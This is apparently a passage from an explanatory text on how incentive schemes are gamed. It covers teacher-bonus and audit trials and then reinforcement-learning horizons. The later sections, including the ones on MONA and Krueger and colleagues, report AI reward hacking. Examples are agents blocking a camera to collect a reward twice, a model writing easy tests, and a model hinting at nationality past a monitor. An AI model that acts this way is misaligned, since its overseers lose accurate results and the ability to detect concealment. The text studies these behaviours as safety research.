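An insurer could get more cases by assessing a whole clinic, and a state could do so by combining several grades in a school. But this dilutes the reward for individual effort. If ten doctors in a clinic share a bonus equally, each receives only a tenth of what their own improvement earns. Results for larger units can also still be noisy. In North Carolina, the largest fifth of schools had about four times as many pupils as the smallest fifth, yet temporary influences still caused more than 60% of the variation in the largest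 schools' yearly changes. Some disturbances, such as bad weather on the day of the test, affect a whole school at once.

A state that can't make schools larger can instead compare each school only with others of similar size. Kane and Staiger suggest giving awards to the top 5% in each size class, which would give large schools a fair chance. But the awards among small schools would still depend heavily on luck. Kane and Staiger would also pay small schools less for a given improvement, because small schools' scores are less reliable. This would limit the money that goes to lucky schools, but it would also weaken the incentive for teachers in small ones.

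None of these statistical remedies prevents salespeople from moving orders across the end of a quarter. A flat commission addresses that problem more directly, but Kishore and colleagues recommend it mainly for jobs with few unpaid tasks. Where unpaid tasks matter, a firm can keep the bonus or enforce a minimum amount of that work. The pharmaceutical firm penalised salespeople who made less than 80% of their required visits to doctors, a threshold of about 7.5 visits a day. After the switch, the average settled only slightly above that threshold. Changing the scheme can also cause problems. Kwak suspects that software companies keep their rising commission rates because experienced salespeople would see any replacement as an attempt to cut their pay, and some would leave.

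## Randomised experiments with people: short-run bonuses and random checks

When the pharmaceutical firm in Kishore and colleagues' study replaced its bonuses with commissions, every territory switched in the same month, so nobody knows how much sales would have grown without the change. In a randomised experiment, a lottery decides who gets the new scheme. This makes the groups alike on average before the scheme starts, even in things nobody recorded, such as ambition or local demand. Any later difference between them is due to the scheme or to chance.

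Chance can still produce large differences between groups, because researchers often assign whole schools or villages to each group. If a share ρ of the variation in test scores lies between schools, and each school tests m pupils, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of unrelated pupils. With ρ = 0.1, a group of fifty schools with 100 pupils each gives as much information as about 460 unrelated pupils. The difference in average scores between two such groups has a standard error of 0.066 standard deviations (SD), so a trial with 10,000 pupils can easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD.

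Experimenters can also measure something that earns no reward. The trial in Kenya used separate exams and the one in Indonesia used holes dug in finished roads, which helped to distinguish real improvement from a better score.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 Kenyan primary schools with below-average results. A Dutch charity offered teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random, prizes for their pupils' results in the yearly district exams. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary. The winners were all teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the schools with the best average scores or the largest improvements, and 24 of the 50 schools could win each year. The charity announced the programme for 1998 and later extended it through 1999.

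The rules left little room for case selection. Only pupils enrolled at the start counted, so a school gained nothing by recruiting stronger pupils. A pupil who missed the exams got zero in English and 15 out of 100 in each of the other six subjects, less than a pupil could expect from guessing. These low scores were meant to stop teachers from letting weak pupils drop out.

The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations (SD), except for participation, which is in percentage points. An increase of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

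| Outcome | First year | Second year | Year after the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Pupils sitting the rewarded exams | +6.4 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| Scores of those who sat the rewarded exams | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Scores on the charity's unrewarded exams | 0.05 | −0.02 | no comparable estimate |

Most of the gain on the formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. If a share p of pupils sit them and score T on average, the school's average is

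pT + (1 − p) · 90/7,

where 90/7, or about 12.9, is the average of six scores of 15 and one of zero. Those who sat the exams in the second year averaged 38, so each additional pupil who took part gained the school about 25 points. Raising participation by 7 percentage points therefore added 1.8 points to the school average. Better exam results added only 1.0, which means that participation accounted for 64% of the combined gain. The calculation treats the additional pupils as average, and Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that they were unusually strong or weak.

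The dropout rate didn't change, so the extra pupils who took the exams would have been enrolled anyway. The exams cost families about $2, and some pupils normally skipped them. Teachers avoided the penalty without achieving what the charity wanted from it.

Better exam technique may explain some of the remaining gain. Head teachers in the prize schools reported more preparation sessions, held in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. The charity's English test in the second year included four fairly hard multiple-choice questions, the format of nearly all the rewarded exams. Pupils in prize schools were 3.6 percentage points more likely to get these right. On 70 questions where pupils had to fill in the answer, the difference was 2.2 points and statistically insignificant. Four questions are not many, but the result fits teachers' advice in preparation sessions never to leave a multiple-choice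 question blank.

Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time, and observers found no change in how they taught. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils reported no increase. In the first year, teachers at one school colluded with exam monitors to help pupils cheat, and the charity disqualified the school for that year.

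The results on the unrewarded exams don't prove that pupils learned nothing extra. The 95% confidence interval for the second-year effect on these exams runs from about −0.14 to 0.11 SD, and the effect isn't statistically significantly different from the one on the rewarded exams. In the first year, when both kinds of exam used multiple choice, the estimated effects were almost the same, so the second-year gap may be due to the change of format as well as the lack of a reward.

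After the programme ended, participation went back to normal and the gain on the formula disappeared. The estimate of 0.08 SD for the rewarded exams is compatible with pupils having kept all of their earlier gain or none of it.

Glewwe and colleagues found no decline in anything the prizes didn't reward, so teachers don't seem to have taken time away from ordinary lessons. This result is closer to Gibbons's version of the multitask model, in which a bonus merely fails to encourage unmeasured work, than to the version in which attention to one task reduces attention to others.

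### Why pupils in India may have gained more

In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Muralidharan and Sundararaman found broader gains in rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on each teacher's own pupils, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school, and 100 to a comparison group. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 SD higher in mathematics and 0.17 SD higher in language. They also scored 0.11 SD higher in science and 0.18 SD higher in social studies, two subjects that earned teachers no bonus.

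As in Kenya, the teachers held more preparation sessions and were absent as often as before. The difference may therefore have more to do with the tests. The Indian tests included questions in an unfamiliar format, designed to show whether pupils understood the ideas, and pupils in bonus schools did better on those too. Cramming helps less with such questions, so teachers who want higher scores have more reason to teach the subject.

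The payment schemes also differed. An Indian teacher's bonus rose with each percentage point of improvement above a minimum, while a Kenyan school either won a prize or got nothing. Kenyan staff who were unlikely to win therefore had little reason to try harder, as with the school awards in North Carolina. The Indian bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's pay, and the Kenyan prizes come to somewhat over 1% when averaged over all 50 schools, so neither scheme offered teachers very much.

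Glewwe and colleagues suggest that rewards for individual teachers may encourage lasting improvements, while a small reward for a whole school's average encourages low-effort ways to raise the score. The Indian results support this only in part, because individual and school-wide bonuses worked equally well in the first year and individual bonuses did better only in the second. But the Indian schools had only a few teachers each, while a typical Kenyan school had twelve, about six of whom taught the upper grades. Teachers in a small school can rely less on their colleagues' efforts.

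Time may also have mattered. The Kenyan teachers knew that their programme was temporary, and many could expect to change schools before any long-term improvement became visible. The Indian programme ran for five years. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses finished 0.54 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.35 SD ahead in language.

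Because these differences occurred together, comparing the two trials can't show which of them mattered. The gains in unrewarded subjects may also have come from exam technique. As Glewwe and colleagues point out, some of the questions were multiple choice, so the same technique could have helped pupils in science as in mathematics. The rewarded skills may also be useful in other subjects. A child who reads better can learn more from a science book, so a bonus for reading could improve science without anyone having to measure science.

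Neither programme increased teacher attendance. Glewwe and colleagues cite another Indian experiment that did reduce absence. It paid teachers for attendance, which monitors from outside the school checked.

### Prepaid bonuses at car dealerships

A firm can change how a bonus feels without changing its size by paying it in advance and taking it back if the employee misses the target. This is called a loss-framed bonus. Many people dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount, so behavioural economists have expected loss-framed bonuses to make employees work harder.

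Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a trial at 294 car dealerships that randomly varied whether sales bonuses were paid before or after the result. The financial incentives were otherwise the same. Prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 5%, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months. Pierce attributes the decline to a stronger incentive for gaming.

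An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a manager can guarantee a $10,000 bonus next month by delaying some of this month's orders, but a few customers will buy elsewhere instead of waiting, which the manager counts as a $15,000 cost. If the bonus is paid afterwards, delaying the orders isn't worthwhile. If the manager already has the money and would otherwise have to return it, and a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good, avoiding the loss is worth $20,000, so the manager delays the orders. A stronger motive to reach a target makes every way of reaching it more attractive, including those that reduce total sales.

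The trial did not vary the period or the number of sales that counted, but it shows that two schemes with the same scoring sample and the same payments can lead to different amounts of gaming. The amounts paid alone cannot explain this difference.

### Audits of village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) comes closer to varying the number of cases checked. In 2003 and 2004, 608 Indonesian villages were about to surface dirt roads with public money. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected some subdistricts, where villages were told before construction began that the agency would audit every project. Auditors would examine the accounts and the road, then present their findings at an open village meeting.

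To measure theft, Olken sent a separate team of engineers to every village after construction, whether or not it faced an audit. They dug ten square holes at random places in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Missing spending was the gap between the village's accounts and this independent estimate,

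ln(reported spending) − ln(estimated actual spending),

which is roughly the share that nobody could account for. Some material always disappears during construction, so the team built four short test roads to find out how much. Villagers heard nothing about the engineers' survey until the surveyors arrived.

The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by 8.5 percentage points, from 27.7 to 19.2 (p = 0.058). The fall was 9.1 points (p = 0.034) when smaller works such as culverts were included. The reduction came from the quantities of materials and labour. Officials hadn't been overstating prices even without the threat of an audit, probably because auditors can easily check what a load of gravel costs.

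Some of the misconduct seems to have shifted to officials hiring their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. The gap between relatives of village officials and other people in the chance of getting paid work on the road was 8 percentage points larger in villages that were certain to be audited than in other villages. For relatives of the project head, it was 14 points larger. These effects are large, since only 30% of surveyed households had anyone working on the road for pay.

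Olken considers favouritism the more likely reason that officials hired relatives, though he has not proven it. Officials might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. If that were the main reason, audits should also have helped people with many social connections, whom an official could monitor almost as easily, but Olken found no clear effect of this kind. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

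Almost a fifth of spending remained unaccounted for even though every village knew an audit was coming. Being audited did not necessarily mean being caught and punished. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly problems such as missing receipts or broken tendering rules, which rarely prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6%.

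With the same punishments, raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% makes the expected penalty 25 times as large. The trial therefore doesn't test whether a few random checks work as well as many. That test would need penalties 25 times as severe in the villages with a 4% chance of an audit. Embarrassment at a village meeting and defeat at an election can't be scaled up like that, and Lazear recommends announcing checks when penalties are limited.

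In the same study, Olken randomly chose villages and had hundreds of people in each invited to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials, a much larger part of the budget, hardly changed. Workers had a personal reason to make sure they were paid, while the whole village shared the benefit of thicker gravel. The choice of who checks a project can therefore affect which part of it improves.

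### Paying for one decision drawn at random

Laboratory experiments test random draws more directly, by comparing people paid for all their decisions with people paid for one chosen at random. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Experimental Methods: Pay One or Pay All* and concluded that paying for only some decisions, or only some participants, works at least as well as paying for everything. It may work better, because someone paid for every decision can treat a loss on one gamble as covered by gains on others.

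Other results are less reassuring. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2015), in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, gave participants the same choices between gambles under different payment rules. Participants' apparent caution depended strongly on the rule, which shouldn't happen if people consider each decision separately. The handbook chapter *Incentives* lists payment rules that don't reward people for following their real preferences among the problems that experimenters often leave unaddressed.

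People thus behave roughly as the theory predicts in many experiments, but not reliably when they choose between gambles.

A random draw causes a different problem when one round affects the next. Economists often study long-term relationships with games that continue after each round with a fixed probability δ. A risk-neutral player paid for every round gives round t a weight of δ^(t−1), the probability of reaching it. Paying only for the last round produces the same relative weights, because the chance that round t is the last is (1 − δ)δ^(t−1). If the experimenter instead draws one of the rounds played, the weight of round t is

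(1 − δ) · (δ^(t−1)/t + δ^t/(t + 1) + δ^(t+1)/(t + 2) + …).

Early rounds are in every draw and are most likely to be picked when the game is short. The table shows how much each later round counts compared with the first if δ = 0.75.

| Round | Paid for all rounds, or only the last | Paid for one random round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 56% | 26% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |

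The random draw effectively shortens the horizon, which biases players towards the present. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2013) derived this bias in *Payment Schemes in Infinite-Horizon Experimental Games* and found results consistent with it in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains now by betraying the other but loses later if the other retaliates.

*A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games* proves that paying players for just the last round is the only scheme that preserves the intended incentives in every game of this kind, even when players aren't risk-neutral. The proof assumes that players discount later rounds at a constant rate and that each round's value doesn't depend on the others. Paying for a single round can therefore give people a reason to care about the future, as long as they can't predict when the game will end.

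### How to test sample size and horizon directly

The teacher trials compared a reward with no reward, and the dealership trial changed when the money arrived. The Indonesian audit experiment changed both the number of villages checked and the expected penalty. Laboratory experiments do compare one paid decision with many, but mostly for choices that take no effort.

To test the effect of sample size directly, researchers could randomly divide insurance claims clerks into three groups with the same expected pay. The employer would score every file in the first group, one file per clerk drawn at random after the work is done in the second, and one file per clerk named beforehand in the third. Someone else would check all the files without affecting anyone's pay. If the theory of the random draw is right, clerks who aren't too averse to risk should work equally well in the first two groups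 and neglect the unscored files in the third. Researchers could test the effect of the horizon by comparing monthly and yearly bonuses that add up to the same amount, and continuing to measure results after the year ends.

Showing that one random file works as well as all of them would take many more people than showing that a named file works worse, because the expected difference is zero. With one independent measurement per clerk, an experimenter needs about 1,570 clerks in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD at the usual 5% level, but only about 63 per group for a difference of 0.5 SD.

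## Short horizons in learning algorithms

A learning program can do lasting damage while maximising its reward correctly. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 now and costs 0.3 in each of the next ten steps, for an overall loss of 2. If the reward counts four steps, the current one and the next three, the shortcut is worth 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1, and the best policy takes it. Counting a fifth step lowers its value to −0.2. With a discount factor γ instead of a fixed end, the shortcut is worth

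1 − 0.3 · (γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰),

which is 0.70 for γ = 0.5 and −0.76 for γ = 0.9. The sign changes at about γ = 0.79. Better training doesn't help an agent with γ = 0.5, because the fault lies in the window and not in the learning. If the shortcut is available at every step, this agent always takes it. It soon gains 1 and pays for ten earlier shortcuts in every step, a net loss of 2 per step.

Although a short horizon encourages actions whose penalties come later, a long one encourages tricks whose rewards come later. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to interfere with a sensor, which then adds 0.3 to the recorded reward in each of the next ten steps but achieves nothing useful. This reverses the signs in the earlier calculation, so the agent with γ = 0.9 now misbehaves and the one with γ = 0.5 doesn't.

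### Tasks that end and training that stops

The length of an episode limits the horizon even without discounting (γ = 1). In a 100-step episode, taking the shortcut increases total reward only in the last four steps, when most of the resulting losses fall after the episode ends. In a four-step episode, it increases total reward at every step. Salespeople similarly pull orders forward near the end of a quarter.

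In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two reasons why an episode may end after a fixed time. The task itself may have a time limit, or the trainers may stop the episode so that the agent can practise from many different starting points.

If the task really ends, taking more risks near the end can be correct, but the agent has to know how much time remains. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can stay put and get no reward, or jump once, which gains 1 but loses 1 in every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last step. An agent that doesn't know the time can't tell which step is the last, and in episodes of three or more steps its best policy is never to jump. A simulated one-legged robot that trained in 300-step episodes, and knew the time remaining, learned to hop and then dive forward just before the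 end. The dive adds distance if the episode ends at 300 steps, but a robot that had to keep going would fall over.

If the trainers merely stopped the episode, the learning rule should allow for what would have happened next. Many algorithms estimate v(s), the reward still to come from each state s. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate for the earlier state towards

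r + γ · v(s′).

Learning algorithms normally drop the second term at the end of an episode, as if nothing could follow. Pardo and colleagues drop it only when the task itself has ended. They tested this on a grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, and episodes lasted at most three steps, too few to reach a goal from some cells. The agent always went for the nearest goal under the usual rule, but for the goal worth 50 under the corrected one. Episodes that started next to that goal taught the agent the value of the cells there, and those values then counted as future reward in episodes that started further away. With the same correction, the one-legged robot learned from episodes of a few hundred steps to hop for at least a million steps.

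The correction also removes the incentive to take the shortcut. With γ = 1, even if an episode stops after one step, the shortcut's estimated value is 1 plus the estimated value of a state with ten penalties still to come, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. For this to work, other episodes must have started in such states, and the agent must be able to observe that the penalties are coming. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states for a similar reason. The correction can't help if nobody records the later penalties.

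### Short-horizon bias

A short horizon can also cause trouble when one program tunes how another learns. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the program uses a small random batch of data to estimate which changes to the network's parameters would lower the loss, a measure of its errors. It then makes a small change of that kind, with the size set by the learning rate. An outer program can tune the learning rate by running the training, measuring the final loss and adjusting the rate. But a full run may take many thousands of steps, and tuning may take thousands of runs, so researchers have often measured the loss after only a few hundred steps.

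Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, show that this leads to learning rates that are far too small. They analyse a simplified problem, the noisy quadratic model, in which the expected loss is

½ · Σ hᵢ (θᵢ² + σᵢ²).

Here θᵢ is the distance from the best parameter value in direction i, hᵢ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise from the random batches. With learning rate α, the average squared distance Aᵢ becomes, after one step of plain gradient descent,

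(1 − αhᵢ)² Aᵢ + α² hᵢ² σᵢ².

The first term shrinks the old error, and the second adds new noise. The loss resembles a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly along the floor but makes them bounce between the sides. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing, so the loss drops at once, but progress along the floor almost stops.

A small example shows how the choice of horizon changes the result. The steep direction has h = 1 and σ² = 1, and the gentle one has h = 0.01 and no noise. Their squared distances start at 1/3 and 100. The table gives the expected loss above the minimum.

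| Steps | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 520 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

A program that looks only 10 steps ahead will choose the lower rate. Using 0.5 for 500 steps and 0.1 for the last 20 is much better and brings the loss down to 0.03. Lowering the rate at any point removes most of the bouncing within a few steps, but there is no quick way to make up for lost progress along the floor.

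The bias requires both noise and directions of unequal steepness. Wu and colleagues note that without noise, the settings that most reduce the loss at the next step are also the best in the long run. The same is true of plain gradient descent with noise if there is only one direction, because a smaller error now is then always a better starting point for later steps. With several unequal directions, two points can have the same loss but differ greatly in how far later steps can reduce it.

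Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate and the momentum, which carries part of each movement over to the next step, in a version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. Choosing the best values one step at a time gave an expected loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best constant values. A schedule that minimised the loss at step 250 reached 4.25.

They found the same bias in a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They tuned the schedule for lowering its learning rate, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned for 100 steps left a training loss more than a thousand times as high as the schedule tuned for 20,000. The gap in the share of digits misread was smaller, but the 100-step schedule still left the network severely undertrained.

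In another experiment, an outer program adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead. The rate quickly fell to very small values, whatever its starting value. Removing the noise from the look-ahead caused the opposite error, with rates so high that training became unstable.

Wu and colleagues gave the outer program far more computation than would be practical, so that any failure would be due to its objective. They warn that a better tuning method would make the network's training worse. This is a pure case of neglect, because the score leaves out progress along the valley floor, which matters only later. Nothing games the score, and the average loss at step 100 can be exactly right.

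### Training optimisers over longer horizons

A learned optimiser is a small neural network that replaces the hand-written rule for updating another network's parameters. To train it, researchers let it update the other network for many steps and calculate how the resulting loss depends on each of the optimiser's parameters. To save computation, they often cut the run into segments and ignore any effect an update has beyond its own segment.

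Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, show that cutting training runs into short segments can reverse the direction of learning. As a simple case, they tuned the learning rate of Adam, a widely used hand-written optimiser, starting close to its best value. Every run covered 10,000 steps, but the length of the segments varied. Short segments moved the learning rate away from its best value and increased the loss. The adjustments calculated from early segments were towards a higher rate, and those from the many later segments were towards a slightly lower one. Their sum tended to point the opposite way from the true adjustment.

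Long segments have a different problem, because each later step multiplies the effect of an early change by some factor. If that factor is 1.1, a hundred steps multiply the effect by about 14,000. Tiny changes to the optimiser can then lead to completely different results, and the calculated adjustments become too large to use.

Metz and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the optimiser's parameters. They combined two estimates of the smoothed loss's slope, each correct on average, giving more weight to the less noisy one. They also lengthened the segments during training from 50 steps to 10,000. The resulting optimiser trained small image-recognition networks faster in actual running time than carefully tuned hand-written ones, and reached a lower loss on new images. With segments fixed at 10 or 100 steps, the optimiser performed poorly.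 Longer segments didn't make up for a badly chosen reward, though. An optimiser rewarded only for lowering the loss on the training images did so quickly but did poorly on new ones.

Later methods can use short segments without this bias. One of them, Persistent Evolution Strategies, randomly changes the optimiser in each segment and keeps a running total of the changes. It relates the loss in each segment to this total, so it still counts the effect of a change in the first segment on the loss in the last.

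Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, used this method and addressed a remaining imbalance. Training runs normally start from a fresh network, so the optimiser trains mostly on the early steps, even after it has learned to handle them. They saved the lowest-loss state from a run and started 80% of later runs from a saved state. On its own, this made training unstable, because the optimiser was trained on late stages before it could make reliable updates. They therefore had it imitate a hand-written optimiser at first and gradually phased out the imitation.

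They trained these optimisers on four tiny image tasks, then tested them on much larger networks. An image-recognition network trained with one older optimiser design had reached 32% accuracy on a standard test. With the same design after the new training, it reached 75%, compared with 74% for AdamW, a standard hand-written optimiser. Not all of this gain comes from the longer horizon, since a comparison method with gradually lengthened runs and imitation had already reached 68%. A newer design also beat AdamW and Muon, another strong hand-written optimiser, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion.

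Researchers can now correct the bias from cutting runs into segments and train over thousands of steps. But runs are still finite, and an optimiser that works well over long runs may not work as well on larger networks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers adapt less well to changes in network size than the best hand-written optimisers.

### Short-sighted learning with far-sighted approval

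MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) uses a short horizon as a safeguard. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn a high reward, such as interfering with a sensor and then collecting the false reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on

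r(s, a) + f(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and f is an overseer's judgement of how useful action a in state s will be later. The overseer may be a person or another model, but must make this judgement without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

In the sensor example, an ordinary agent with a long horizon can learn by trial and error that interfering increases its total reward. If the overseer doesn't foresee any benefit, f is 0 and interfering is worth −1 under MONA, so the agent has no reason to do it, even if the overseer doesn't understand or notice the trick.

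The shortcut is a harder case because the result depends on whether the overseer foresees its harm. If the overseer does, it sets f to −3, which makes the shortcut worth −2. If not, it sets f to 0, and the agent takes the shortcut because it is worth 1. An ordinary agent with a long horizon would have learned about the harm from experience. MONA therefore keeps the agent from learning unforeseen ways to gain reward later, but also from learning to avoid unforeseen harm.

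Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's judgements are perfect. If those judgements correctly predict how well an expert would do after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. These results concern the reward as specified, so they don't show that the resulting behaviour is what the designer wanted.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected how the agent learned to act in earlier steps.

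- In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy, and programs that passed them but did badly on held-out tests. MONA scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on the held-out ones.
- In the second, a language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training led the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its decisions became much less accurate. With MONA the change made no difference,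 and the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
- The third was a simple grid world where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it recorded the block going in, so an agent that obstructed the camera could collect the reward twice. Agents with a long horizon did this, while MONA agents pushed in one block as intended.

The grid world also shows a trade-off between horizon and oversight. With accurate approval, the agent could complete the task with a horizon of one step. As the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but it used the camera trick again when the horizon was too long. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without the trick at some intermediate horizon.

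The loan experiment is weaker evidence about monitoring than it may seem. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality openly. The model still used hints, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor therefore seems to have failed to prevent the concealment rather than caused it.

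In another version of the experiment, a fixed copy of a model finished the task, and the score for its decision served as the approval. The summaries then hinted at nationality again, and the fixed model's decisions followed the hints. The horizon was still short, but the approval now depended on outcomes, so training rewarded summaries that influenced the next decision. This rules out some convenient ways of automating the overseer. Even a human forecaster could cause a milder version of the problem by correctly predicting that a summary with hints will score well and not objecting to the hints.

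MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write a program that returns the expected answers to its own tests. Which hacks MONA prevents therefore depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may be difficult with highly capable systems.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo made in the board game Go. Expert players first took it for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

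A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. An action that looks good for one step may happen to be the first part of a longer hack. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), which raises the possibility of a model learning to pursue its own goals within a task, even if its training rewards only the next step. MONA removes one source of pressure towards long-term schemes, but a model may have learned to pursue them elsewhere.

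The experiments are small. Both language-model settings have only two steps, and the researchers designed all three settings so that a multi-step hack was available. In the programming task, they also told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected the agents to learn to collude under ordinary training but not under MONA. The agents sometimes explored collusion under ordinary training, but they settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

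### When a short-sighted learner still affects the future

Setting the discount factor to zero may not be enough to make a learner short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a game in which an agent plays repeatedly against its own previous choice. These are the agent's rewards.

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
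|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, even though always cooperating would yield more reward in the long run. Cooperation is undesirable here because it stands for any attempt to influence later steps when the designer wants the learner to consider only the present.

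A standard policy-gradient learner, which makes actions more likely when they earn more reward, almost always defected. Learners cooperated more when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that happens to cooperate often also tends to benefit from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores better and the method copies it. Selection among learners therefore has the same effect as taking the future into account, even though no individual learner does so. Large populations and frequent selection made cooperation more common.

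Selection can have this effect even if it happens after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step and is now earning the reward for that. The score for its current policy therefore includes the benefits of its past behaviour.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner without any selection. Q-learning with γ = 0 estimates the average immediate reward of each action. Most of the learner's experience of each action comes from periods when it usually chooses that action. Its estimates therefore compare rewards near 0 for cooperating with rewards near −0.5 for defecting, instead of comparing the two actions after the same previous choice. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

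These results matter for methods like MONA, which need each action to be independent of later rewards. A developer who trains several versions with MONA and keeps the one with the best long-term results is again selecting on outcomes. Choosing once among a few versions applies much less selection pressure than thousands of rounds would, but repeating the choice over many generations of models could gradually favour the strategies that MONA should exclude.

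Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learns to predict what its users will click on. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from making users easier to predict. The faster change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, so the problem would not have appeared with less accurate learners. The simulation was built so that recommendations change users, so it shows how a training method can amplify such changes but not how large they are in real services.

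Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by moving the learners between separate copies of the environment after each step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, so it gains no advantage in the selection. In the repeated game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% when a small population went through selection after every step. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

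## Training signals estimated from few samples

Language models often learn from small samples even when the horizon is long enough. A model may attempt each problem only 4 to 16 times before it is updated, and the program that scores the attempts may itself have been trained on a limited number of human judgements. Luck can therefore distort any single update, but more noise doesn't automatically mean more reward hacking. Over hundreds or thousands of updates, luck tends to average out, while an exploit that always earns the reward is reinforced each time the model happens to use it.

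### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models on problems that a program can check. The model makes G attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem. If rollout i earns the reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, GRPO gives the rollout the weight

(rᵢ − m)/s,

usually called its advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If each rollout either succeeds or fails and k of them succeed, each success gets a weight of √((G − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(G − k)). These are the weights in a group of eight.

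| Successes | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

In a group of eight rollouts, a lone success gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

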